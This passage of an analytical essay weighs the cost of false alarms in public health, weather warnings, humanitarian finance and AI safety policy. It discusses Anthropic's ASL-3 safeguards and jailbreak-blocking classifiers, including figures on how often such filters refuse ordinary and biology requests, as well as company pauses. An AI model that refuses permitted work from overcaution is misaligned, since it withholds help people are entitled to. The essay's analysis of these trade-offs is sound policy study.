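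Vaccination began on 1 October, but the feared pandemic never came. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had been vaccinated. Epidemiologists later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

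*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review of the decision written for the next health secretary, criticised experts for overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and officials for committing themselves to more than they had to decide at the time. Nobody had prepared to reconsider the plan if the virus failed to spread, or thought enough about the long-term credibility of health institutions. Experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2% to 20%, but the public did not hear those numbers.

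Even a 2% chance could justify making a vaccine against another 1918 flu pandemic, but it is much harder to argue that it justified giving the vaccine to everyone before the virus had appeared anywhere else. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control at the time and lost his job soon afterwards, still argued thirty years later that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

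The episode is weak evidence that false alarms destroy trust, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody can observe how many Americans would have accepted later vaccines without the campaign. The vaccine also injured people, which would have damaged trust even if the pandemic had come.

### The "fake pandemic" of 2009

In 2009 the WHO had a pre-set trigger for declaring an influenza pandemic. It graded the threat from new influenza viruses in six phases, and phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained spread in communities in at least two WHO regions. It declared phase 6 for a new H1N1 virus on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. The definition was based on how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, so the declaration committed them to large purchases.

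Most 2009 H1N1 infections turned out to be mild. In early 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of pushing the WHO into declaring a fake pandemic. The alarm was correct by the WHO's definition, though, because the virus did spread around the world. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. People who took "pandemic" to mean something like 1918 still felt that the WHO had misled them.

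An independent committee reviewed the WHO's response in 2011. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the 1978 book on swine flu. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and wanted a better way to measure severity. The alarm led the WHO to abandon its trigger in 2013. New guidance replaced the numbered phases with four broad ones describing the global situation, and advised countries to base their actions on their own assessments of risk.

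France has some of the clearest data on trust. It ordered 94 million doses of pandemic vaccine and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1) pandemic in France* (Peretti-Watel et al., 2013) compared national surveys and found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Uptake of the seasonal flu vaccine among people at higher risk fell from about 60% in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52% a year later.

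If the false alarm caused that whole drop and L is 100, k would be about 8 for one later winter, and more if uptake stayed low. But the French government had also used mass vaccination centres instead of family doctors, and many people feared that the new vaccine was unsafe. The data can't separate those causes from the feeling that the threat had been exaggerated.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide better evidence because US forecasters issue many of them and record what happens after each one. About three in four are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place.

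*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning length, the study found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. This is the strongest evidence for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because deaths don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But the study did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

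Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 residents of counties with tornado warnings what they had done, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have taken shelter. However, a county's actual rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, so it is unclear why the rate would have affected what they did. They may have picked up a habit from their neighbours without forming an opinion about the warnings' accuracy, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

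Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both false alarms and failures to warn lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and with it their stated willingness to respond to future warnings.

A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no effect. It matched answers from four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States to five years of official records. The average participant lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings had been false, but thought the figure was 39%. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

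Lim and colleagues also asked how people felt when a warning proved false. The biggest changes were increases in relief and gratitude, and anger did not rise significantly. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

These results are reassuring, but they rely on self-reported behaviour. The official false-alarm rates also varied too little for a good test. For about 30% of the participants, every warning in their county had been false. The study can show that people still respond where nearly all alarms are false, but it provides little evidence about how they would behave if only half were.

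### Experiments with money at stake

In an experiment, researchers can vary the number of false alarms and keep nearly everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads against ice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the design in detail. Salting cost a virtual $1,000 each time, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised each student, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salting. Students could win small cash prizes.

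| Computer recommends salt at a freeze risk of | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who received advice made the same choices as students who didn't. Raising the number of false alarms from 29 to 38 reduced the score from 1.16 to 1.05, or by about 1% per additional false alarm. But the additional alarms came on nights when the chance of a freeze was between 10% and 20% and salting wasn't worth the money. Students who ignored that advice may simply have been making good decisions.

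The computer in the last row gave the fewest false alarms and students rated it the most trustworthy, yet its advice had no effect on what they did. It had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. People can therefore approve of a system that rarely gives warnings and still not act on its advice, which is a problem for anyone who tries to measure k with opinion polls.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a cost-loss game for cash. Some saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. Past errors made people less likely to follow advice to depart from their usual choice. They estimate that each error cut the odds of following such advice by about 5% for people who could see the probability and about 9% for those who saw only the recommendation. A recommendation given without a probability sounds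 certain, so people blame it more when it is wrong.

These effects are small. At the compliance rates in the game, a single false alarm lowers the response to the next alarm by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. With L = 100, that gives a k of roughly 0.5 to 2 if only one real alarm follows, and a break-even probability of about 1.5% to 3%. Both experiments therefore suggest that k is well below 10. But the participants were students playing for small sums, and each wrong alarm cost them only a few tokens. Nobody knows whether the same numbers would hold for a government that had halted an industry.

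### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "false alarm". Forecasters count a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or after the warning expires. A resident who sees wrecked houses in the next town may count that warning as correct, or as a near miss. Trainor and colleagues found that definitions varied widely, and the weather service does not tell people which warnings it classed as false. This may be why people in the south-east thought false alarms were less than half as common as they were. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants see the result of every decision immediately.

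The effect of false alarms also depends on how much people have to do in response. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, and it is easy to feel grateful when nothing happens. Evacuating a town is much more disruptive. Carnation, a Washington state town below a large dam, had eight false alarms in four years from its dam-collapse siren. At the first, in July 2020, residents jammed the roads, and some thought they were about to die. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor has driven up to the evacuation site each time the siren has sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". k was clearly large for these frequent, frightening false alarms.

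The cause of the alarm may matter too. Faults and workers' mistakes set off Carnation's sirens, so the alarms had nothing to do with the dam's condition, whereas a false tornado warning usually starts with a dangerous storm. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) advises agencies that a single false alarm usually won't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, but that repeated false alarms are different. Explanations don't persuade everyone, though. After Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned of a ballistic missile in 2018, at least one resident told researchers he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

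Finally, studies that count only false alarms can overlook the effect of missed events. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023), in which participants decided over ten seasons whether to pay for protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms paid for less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons paid for more protection, whether or not the forecast warned them, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season.

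The studies suggest that k is above zero but usually small when responding is easy, and that it can become very large when alarms are frequent, burdensome and unexplained. The deaths that Simmons and Sutter counted are a reason to take k seriously even when responding is easy.

### Forecasters who tried to cry wolf less often

Agencies have often acted as though k were large without measuring it. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes warning fatigue as conventional wisdom and gives the US National Weather Service as an example. By 2010 the service was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make people complacent.

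In 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, and the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected also fell, from 75% to 58%.

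For every 100 tornadoes, those figures imply about 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses, so forecasters avoided four false alarms for each extra tornado they missed. That is a good exchange only if four false alarms cost more than one miss. With C = 1 and L = 100, k would have to be at least 24, far above what the experiments suggest. (The comparison is unfair if the missed tornadoes were mostly weak ones, and an emergency manager quoted in the article thinks that some of them were not a cause for concern.)

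The WHO may have made a similar adjustment after 2009. Its long delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014 had several causes, but the recent accusation that it had invented a pandemic probably made the decision harder. If so, k includes a harm that the psychological studies don't measure, which is that the people who give warnings also become more reluctant to give them.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

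In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and critics often cite the episode as the first false alarm raised by people worried about AI.

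OpenAI delayed one model by nine months over a danger that was serious but far short of extinction. This was a false alarm in the sense that the feared harm did not follow. The delay itself was a small burden, so the cost-loss rule could justify it even at a low probability of harm. The damage to trust may have been greater, since people still bring up the delay seven years later.

The charge has since broadened. At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose spoke of a "crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing models and the world had not ended. Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too. Her comparison is fairly weak. Victorian doctors worried that train travel caused madness, and New Yorkers worried about electrocution from overhead wires,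 but no body of experts warned that either technology could kill everyone.

Roose's version is more serious, though critics who make it seldom cite a dated prediction of catastrophe that failed and more often cite proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, including a commitment to halt or withdraw any that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already published a model above that level, Llama 2, and no disaster followed. Defenders reply that proposing a safeguard is different from predicting a catastrophe, which is true and matters for judging whether the advocates were good forecasters. But a trigger set at 10²³ operations would have fired for many harmless models. Those would have been false alarms whatever the advocates had predicted, and companies would have paid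 for the response each time.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defends people who raise alarms. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, but people now use "crying wolf" for any honest warning that isn't followed by a disaster. Like the basic cost-loss rule, her argument allows many false alarms for each real attack. She worries that people who see real dangers will stay silent because they think they can raise only one alarm in a lifetime. Others make the same point with a boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find nothing, call him an alarmist and stay home when a wolf does come.

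This defence weakens as quiet nights accumulate. Suppose the villagers think it equally likely that the boy's 5% is accurate and that there are no wolves at all. Their confidence in the boy should fall from 50% to 49% after one quiet night, to about 26% after 20, and to about 4% after 60. Similarly, if someone warned of a 5% risk of catastrophe from each of 60 models and none occurred, they should expect to lose credibility and would deserve to lose it.

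Grace accepts that people can excuse any number of false alarms by saying they warned only of a low probability. She proposes recording people's predictions and scoring them. This requires warnings with numbers and dates, and many AI warnings have neither. Sensible listeners will learn to ignore vague warnings too, even though such warnings can never be proved wrong.

The fable also leaves out that the shepherd and the villagers may have different stakes. If a lost flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm for the shepherd but only ten times worse for the villagers, the shepherd may still be right to risk a twentieth false alarm when the villagers have good reason to stay at home. Governments that hear warnings about AI are in the villagers' position if they expect to pay for the response but doubt that they will benefit.

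Successful responses can also reduce trust. Many people remember the millennium bug as a panic over nothing because little went wrong on 1 January 2000, after programmers had spent years fixing computers that stored the year as two digits. If people count every averted disaster as a false alarm, the cost of acting is C + k whether or not the danger was real, and the threshold becomes (C + k) / L. In the example with k = 10, the threshold rises only from 10% to 11%, because most alarms at that level are false anyway. The effect is larger for warnings that are usually right.

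### The pause that might look like a false alarm

Karnofsky fears that people would see a company's lone pause as crying wolf. None of the studies tests this directly, but several give it some support. A pause of years would be extremely disruptive, more like an evacuation than an hour sheltering in the basement. The company could not point to an event that explained the alarm, and nobody would learn for a long time whether the company had been right.

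Those conditions don't apply to every pause. OpenAI confirmed Astra's critical hacking ability only 25 days after pausing part of its work on the model, so people could not easily call the pause a false alarm about what the model could do. A company risks less trust when it pauses over a question that tests can settle within weeks. Karnofsky's fear is more reasonable in biology, where Anthropic still had no clear answer after nine months.

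His argument also leaves out m. A company that keeps quiet to protect its credibility will lose most of it if its model then causes a disaster the company had privately considered possible. The Hembach-Stunden experiment suggests that people would then distrust the company's assurances of safety, perhaps for good reason.

### What would measure k for AI

The simplest test is a survey experiment. Researchers could have a randomly chosen half of the participants read about an earlier warning that had proved false. They would then give every participant the same new warning about an AI model and ask whether they would support a pause. The difference in support between the two halves, in percentage points, gives a rough value of k for L = 100. Other groups could read the earlier warning with a stated probability, or with an explanation of why it had been wrong. The most useful participants would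 be legislators' staff and regulators, because many AI warnings are meant for them and they may react differently from the public.

Such an experiment could detect a large effect but not a small one. If half of the participants would normally support the pause, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, and about 39,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 49%. Even that one-point fall means a k of about 1, which doubles the break-even probability in the example. A study that reports no cry-wolf effect could therefore easily have missed one large enough to change the right threshold.

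Behaviour would be better evidence than opinions. AI models now find many software flaws, and companies warn the people who run the affected systems. Researchers could measure how quickly those people install the fixes, and whether they slow down after warnings about flaws that attackers never used. They could then estimate k from professionals' real decisions, although installing a fix costs far less than pausing an AI project.

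AI companies could also look at their own records. Google DeepMind's alert for cyberattacks has fired for at least three models that the company then judged to be below the critical level. The company could check whether its experts spent as long on the third review as on the first, and whether senior staff read the result as promptly. If later reviews were shorter only because staff had become more efficient, those reviews should still catch a dangerous model. The company could test this by occasionally slipping in invented results that should cause alarm.

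## How false alarms have been made cheaper

Under the cost-loss rule, halving the cost of a response halves the probability of harm needed to justify it. A trigger can therefore fire on an earlier, weaker sign when its response is cheap. Humanitarian agencies have more practice with such triggers than AI companies do, because they often act on forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

### Actions worth taking anyway

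Anticipatory action is the term agencies use for work they fund and start on a forecast or early sign, under a plan agreed beforehand. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre acknowledges that agencies will sometimes have "acted in vain" because the expected disaster did not come. It works with forecasters and local communities to agree which actions are worth taking at a given probability, then sets a budget for each in advance. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, 2015) offers a way to choose actions that fit both the time a warning allows and the risk that it is false.

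The safest choice is an action that helps people even if nothing happens. *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026), from the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), requires that after a false alarm the assistance "still benefits people and causes no harm". In the Red Cross cholera plans that Alcayna and colleagues describe, a flood or a sudden movement of people can set off hygiene campaigns over a wide area before anyone is suspected of having cholera. Once the Red Cross has approved a plan, the national society can spend part of the budget on readiness before any such event, for example by storing chlorine tablets near the places most at risk. If cholera never arrives, clean water and soap still prevent other kinds of diarrhoea.

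Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* describes how the Mozambican Red Cross activated its cyclone plan in Buzi district in December 2020, three days before the storm was due. The plan was meant for winds of at least 120 km/h, and a severe tropical storm is by definition weaker, so strictly this was a false alarm. But less than four weeks later Cyclone Eloise flooded the same district, where any buckets and purification tablets left over from Chalane would have been useful.

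Low-regret actions still cost money, and a fund that supports many plans is likely to pay for some false alarms every year. Suppose a fund backs 20 plans, each of which should be triggered once in five years and costs $250,000 when it is. The fund needs $1 million a year for real events, or $2 million if there is one false alarm for every real event. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), the international Red Cross federation's assessment of simplified plans, lists false activations among the risks to the scheme's finances.

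### A small response first

Agencies can also split the response into stages. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action for epidemics* outlines readiness work before any trigger, low-cost actions after a first trigger, and all other actions after a second trigger based on stronger evidence. For cholera, the first trigger might be a flood and the second a certain number of suspected cases. After the second trigger, agencies can search for patients and set up places for them to drink rehydration fluid.

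The Malagasy Red Cross has a two-stage plan for cyclones, described in Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar*. The first stage starts when any one of three forecasting centres gives a chance above 50% that a tropical storm or cyclone will make landfall within seven days. The full response starts only when the national weather service forecasts landfall within 48 to 72 hours, with winds above 118 km/h. When Gezani approached in February 2026, the society activated only part of its plan. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026) puts the budget at 38,480 Swiss francs to help 7,300 people, or about five francs each. The Mozambican Red Cross also limited its response, to some "no regret" actions in one district, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions*.

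An example shows how much responding in stages can save. Suppose one alarm in ten is true, a full response costs 20 and readiness costs 1. Responding fully to all ten alarms costs 200. An agency could instead get ready each time and wait for a second sign, which appears for the true alarm and for one of the nine false ones. It would then spend 10 on readiness and 40 on two full responses, for a total of 50. This saves 150, so responding in stages is worthwhile if waiting adds less than 150 to the losses from the real danger.

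Phasing can also make a weak sign worth using. If ten full responses cost 200 and avert a loss of 100, the agency would do better to ignore the alarms. The phased version costs 50, so it is worthwhile as long as the delay lets through less than half of that loss.

To find the break-even probability for the first stage, let r be the cost of readiness, C the cost of the full response, L the loss it averts and f the share of false alarms that the second sign fails to weed out. If the delay does no harm, getting ready is worthwhile when

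p > (r + f × C) / (L − C + f × C).

With r = 1, C = 20, L = 100 and f = 1/9, the threshold is about 4%, compared with 20% without a readiness stage. The agency can therefore start on a sign that is right one time in 25, instead of waiting for one that is right one time in five.

This assumes that the second sign appears for every real danger. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the second sign misses one real danger in five. Phasing then loses about 200 per real danger to save about 150, even if the delay itself is harmless. Missing a danger at the second stage matters more when the possible loss is larger, so a phased trigger for a catastrophe needs a very sensitive second sign.

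### Standing a response down

The Madagascar plan also has a rule for stopping. Staff recheck the forecasts between 24 and 48 hours before the expected landfall. If the cyclone has changed course and nobody has yet mobilised the communities, staff can halt the distribution and return the goods to the warehouse. Once people know help is coming, staff go ahead whatever the forecast, because withdrawing it could cause social tension.

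A stop rule lowers the cost of a false alarm by the amount the agency can still recover. If goods worth 12 of the 20 can go back to the warehouse, a false alarm costs 8 when staff stop in time. In the example above, this reduces the total from 50 to 38.

Less can be recovered as a response proceeds, so the best time to reconsider is just before an irreversible step. In the 1976 swine flu campaign, that point came between making the vaccine and injecting it.

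### Tuning thresholds on past outbreaks

Since 2010 a computer system has searched China's daily records for unusual rises in hand, foot and mouth disease, a mostly mild infection of young children. It compares each county's latest count with the average for an earlier week. If the rise is large enough, the system texts local health staff. They review the cases, gather more information from clinics, and visit only if an outbreak still seems likely.

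Li, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, counted 106,005 of these signals in two years. Staff considered only 2,361 worth a field investigation, and these led to 573 confirmed outbreaks. That is 185 signals, but only about four field investigations, for each confirmed outbreak. If a desk check costs 1 unit and a field investigation 20 (invented figures), investigating every signal would have cost about 2.1 million units. Checking every signal at a desk and investigating only the 2,361 would have cost about 153,000.

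The system detected 93% of the outbreaks that health departments recorded, and the 45 it missed all stayed small. Outbreaks averaged 15.8 cases, down from 19.4 in the two years before, and local staff reported them about a day sooner. This is weak evidence that the system limited their spread, because there was no comparison group. Nearly all of the drop in average size came from outbreaks of more than 20 cases, and a few very large ones in the earlier period could account for much of it.

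Even cheap checks add up. Li and colleagues write that so many false signals harm the morale and workload of health staff, and they recommend adjusting the thresholds to local disease levels. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Performance of Outbreak Detection Algorithms*, had tested this idea on a year of data from Shandong province, which had 108 outbreaks in 142 counties. They first chose the best single threshold for the whole province, then a separate one for counties with low, middle and high levels of the disease. They did this for three versions of the detection formula:

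| Formula | Signals, one threshold | Signals, three thresholds | Outbreaks detected, one threshold | Outbreaks detected, three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3,490 | 3,341 | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| C2 | 3,324 | 2,930 | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| C3 | 3,192 | 2,862 | 91.7% | 95.4% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, although moving a cut-off normally reduces one and increases the other. Both fell because the separate thresholds also use the county's usual level of disease, which in effect makes the measurement better. Most of the gain in signals came from a stricter threshold in counties where the disease was uncommon. The results probably overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and tested them on the same year.

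Local tuning does not always reduce false alarms. In *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017) studied six diseases in one district of Shanghai. The national threshold triggers an alert when a week's cases exceed those in 80% of comparable past weeks. They kept this threshold for mumps and scarlet fever, lowered it for the other four, and added 288 simulated outbreaks to the 2015 data. The new thresholds generally detected outbreaks sooner, by two days for the smallest chickenpox outbreaks, but gave more false alarms, which is the usual trade-off. Wang and colleagues chose thresholds that agreed with another statistical rule rather than with confirmed outbreaks, so they may have copied that rule's mistakes.

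How well a threshold works depends on the disease. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* (Kuang, Yang and colleagues, 2012) notes that the Chinese system had done worst on diseases with many cases but few outbreaks, where chance clusters are common. *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* found that the system caught every reported dengue outbreak and gave few false signals.

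### Paying for false alarms in advance

Insurers include the expected cost of false alarms in the premium, so the buyer pays for them. Suppose a policy pays $10 million and its trigger correctly fires once in 20 years, for an average payout of $500,000 a year. If the trigger also fires falsely once in 20 years, the average payout rises to $1 million a year, and the premium has to at least double.

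Madhav and colleagues treat a payout that exceeds the actual losses as a false positive. They worry that such payouts make a scheme look like a lottery, and suggest that the contract could limit the money to uses that arise only in a real epidemic, reimburse only what a country has already spent, or require proof of loss before paying. These conditions protect the insurer but add auditing and paperwork. Full proof of loss could also take months or years, and speed is the main reason for using a pre-set trigger.

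Another possibility is to move unspent money into a flexible fund for other crises, including outbreaks that the trigger misses. If a country received $10 million for a false alarm and spent $2 million investigating it, the remaining $8 million would go to the fund. This would remove most of the waste, but only if the country and the donors agreed on how much was really unspent and the country gave the money up. Madhav and colleagues know of no scheme that handles false alarms, though several have cash windows for outbreaks that the trigger misses.

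A simpler protection is to release less money at a time. The cholera plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo can now release $750,000 up to four times in two years, so one false alarm can't use up the budget. According to OCHA, the current version requires at least one confirmed case as well as unusual figures, and no longer includes a scenario for floods and displacement. This makes false alarms rarer, but the plan can no longer release money before people fall ill.

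### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 provisionally and could remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. In the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic accepted that it might, for a substantial period, apply the safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

The procedure for lifting safeguards was less developed than the procedure for imposing them. The policy's follow-up assessment covered only whether a model needed the next level up, ASL-4. Anthropic promised to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, which would have been a natural time to check whether a model still needed them. That question matters much less now, because by September 2026 Anthropic had accepted that its newest model had the weapons capability.

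If Opus 4 was a false alarm, it mainly used up staff time and computing power and led the model to refuse some ordinary requests. Anthropic expected the required level of security to take up roughly 5–10% of its employees. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper its researchers published in January 2025, reported that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filters used 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with a million requests a day, that increase means about 3,800 extra refusals daily.

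A year later the researchers had reduced both costs. Their new design runs a cheap check on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful filter. This is the method that Chinese health staff use when they review a signal before visiting. The new filters refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 500 requests in a million, and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large filter that reads everything. (These are results for research versions, so the filters in Anthropic's products may perform differently.)

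The averages don't show which users are refused most often. If one request in a hundred concerns biology and all of the extra refusals fall on those requests, a rate of 0.38% means that the filters block 38% of biology questions, and a rate of 0.05% means that they block 5%. At the higher rate, the model would be nearly useless to a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's policy therefore allowed vetted users to have a version with fewer safeguards, provided that the company had other controls in place.

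Filters can also improve with use, which capability thresholds can't. They make millions of decisions a day, and staff can review a sample of the refusals to find mistakes. That is far more data than Zhang and colleagues had from 108 outbreaks. A company decides whether a new model has crossed a threshold only a few times a year, and often never learns whether it was right.

### Why a pause is a different kind of response

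If Anthropic could not put the full safeguards in place at once, its 2025 policy called for interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for dangerous subjects. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed least for customers. If interim measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was adequate. These responses differ greatly in what they cost after a false alarm:

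| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests and a report to senior staff | Staff time | Nothing to reverse |
| Stronger protection against theft | Staff and slower work, but it also stops ordinary thieves | Easy, though there is little reason to |
| Filters on one dangerous subject | Refused requests and some computing power | Quick |
| Release to vetted users first | Everyone else waits | Quick |
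| Withdrawing a model already on sale | Customers lose a tool they rely on | Possible, but some may not return |
| Pausing training | The whole project falls behind | Work can restart, but the lost time is gone |
| Deleting the weights | The full cost of training the model again | None |

Extra tests and stronger security are low-regret even by OCHA's standard, since they have some value whether or not the model is dangerous. Filters and vetted access are cheap, but they do some harm to people with good reasons for asking, so they need exemptions and regular review. The responses in the last three rows are not low-regret. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, which is a reason to delay it while there is doubt.

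A filter affects a small share of requests, while a pause withholds a model's benefits from everyone, and the loss grows every week. Suppose either would avert a loss of 100, but the filter itself causes a loss of 1 and a long pause a loss of 50. The filter is then worthwhile once the probability of the danger reaches 1%, and the pause only at 50%. A company that ties both to the same threshold will either add filters far too late or pause far too readily. It can avoid this by using separate triggers, adding filters when it can't rule out a dangerous capability and starting a long pause only on much stronger evidence. The exception is a danger that filters can't reduce, such as theft of the model by a hostile state.

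A pause can cost less if it is narrow and likely to be short, as OpenAI's partial pause on Astra was. Companies can also prepare for a pause, as the Red Cross prepares for the possibility that it will act in vain. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to set expectations inside the company that pauses might happen. It could have gone further by keeping enough cash to cover a few months' delay and not promising customers a release date.

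The same policy had a phased trigger for AI research. The early sign was a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached that point, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then. This readiness stage was sensible because the company knew how to build that level of security and could use it for other purposes.

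It is much harder to prepare for the highest thresholds, where the policy would have required protection against state-backed thieves. A company can fund research into such protection in response to a weak early sign, and most of that work would be useful even if the alarm proved false, but the research may not succeed before the full trigger fires.

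## Do commitments hold when the trigger fires?

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its partial pause. Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause lasting years, and the company dropped that commitment before any model triggered it. Both companies had written their rules in advance, but the rule that survived was much easier to follow.

The case for deciding early is that it is harder to decide well during a crisis. Madhav and colleagues argue that a trigger works quickly because officials have already made the decision, and that it shields them from the political pressure that builds once a crisis begins. A minister who closes markets under a published rule, for example, can point to the rule when criticised. Officials who use their judgement instead can weigh scientific uncertainty, but also the next election, their reputations and the damage to the economy.

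This protection works only if the rule is hard to override. The World Bank's pandemic insurance was slow, but it met this condition. Investors had put up their money in advance, so they lost it when COVID-19 met the conditions, whether or not they agreed with the decision. The rule for declaring an Ebola outbreak over is easier to override, as Uganda showed when it stopped its countdown early.

### Rewards and penalties in epidemics

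On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, soon named omicron. Within days the United Kingdom, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch scientists then found omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, before South Africa's report. South Africa had found the variant because its scientists were looking carefully, and it lost travel and trade as a result.

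Other governments may learn from this that it is safer to report late. Madhav and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for travel restrictions, to prevent a hasty reaction that punishes the country with the best surveillance. The triggers would have to depend on something other than who reports first, such as the share of arriving travellers who test positive. Governments imposing restrictions would also have to abide by them, and no international body can force them to.

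A government that expects a payout at a certain number of cases may instead be tempted to relax its control measures until it reaches that number. Madhav and colleagues find it more plausible that a government would choose weak measures to protect its economy, knowing that the payout would offset some of the losses if those measures failed. But the payouts are usually too small for this to matter much. The World Bank's scheme paid each country about $3 million on average. If weak measures raised the chance of a payout by 20 percentage points, the government's expected gain would be $600,000, very little compared with the cost of an epidemic.

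A payout can also change how a country counts cases. Lassa fever circulates constantly in parts of West Africa, and many cases go unrecorded, so a government could reach a threshold just by testing more people. An insurer would object because it based its price on the old level of testing, but the extra testing benefits public health. It is more worrying when the body that declares an emergency also receives the money, since outsiders can't tell whether the disease or the payout prompted the declaration.

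People can still dispute what an exact rule covers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and their clients went to court over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one event or two. A similar question arises in epidemic insurance, where a new variant of a virus may or may not count as a new event. It also arises in AI frameworks when a duty applies to each new model, because a developer could present a large improvement as a series of small updates.

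### Pressure on the people who judge the models

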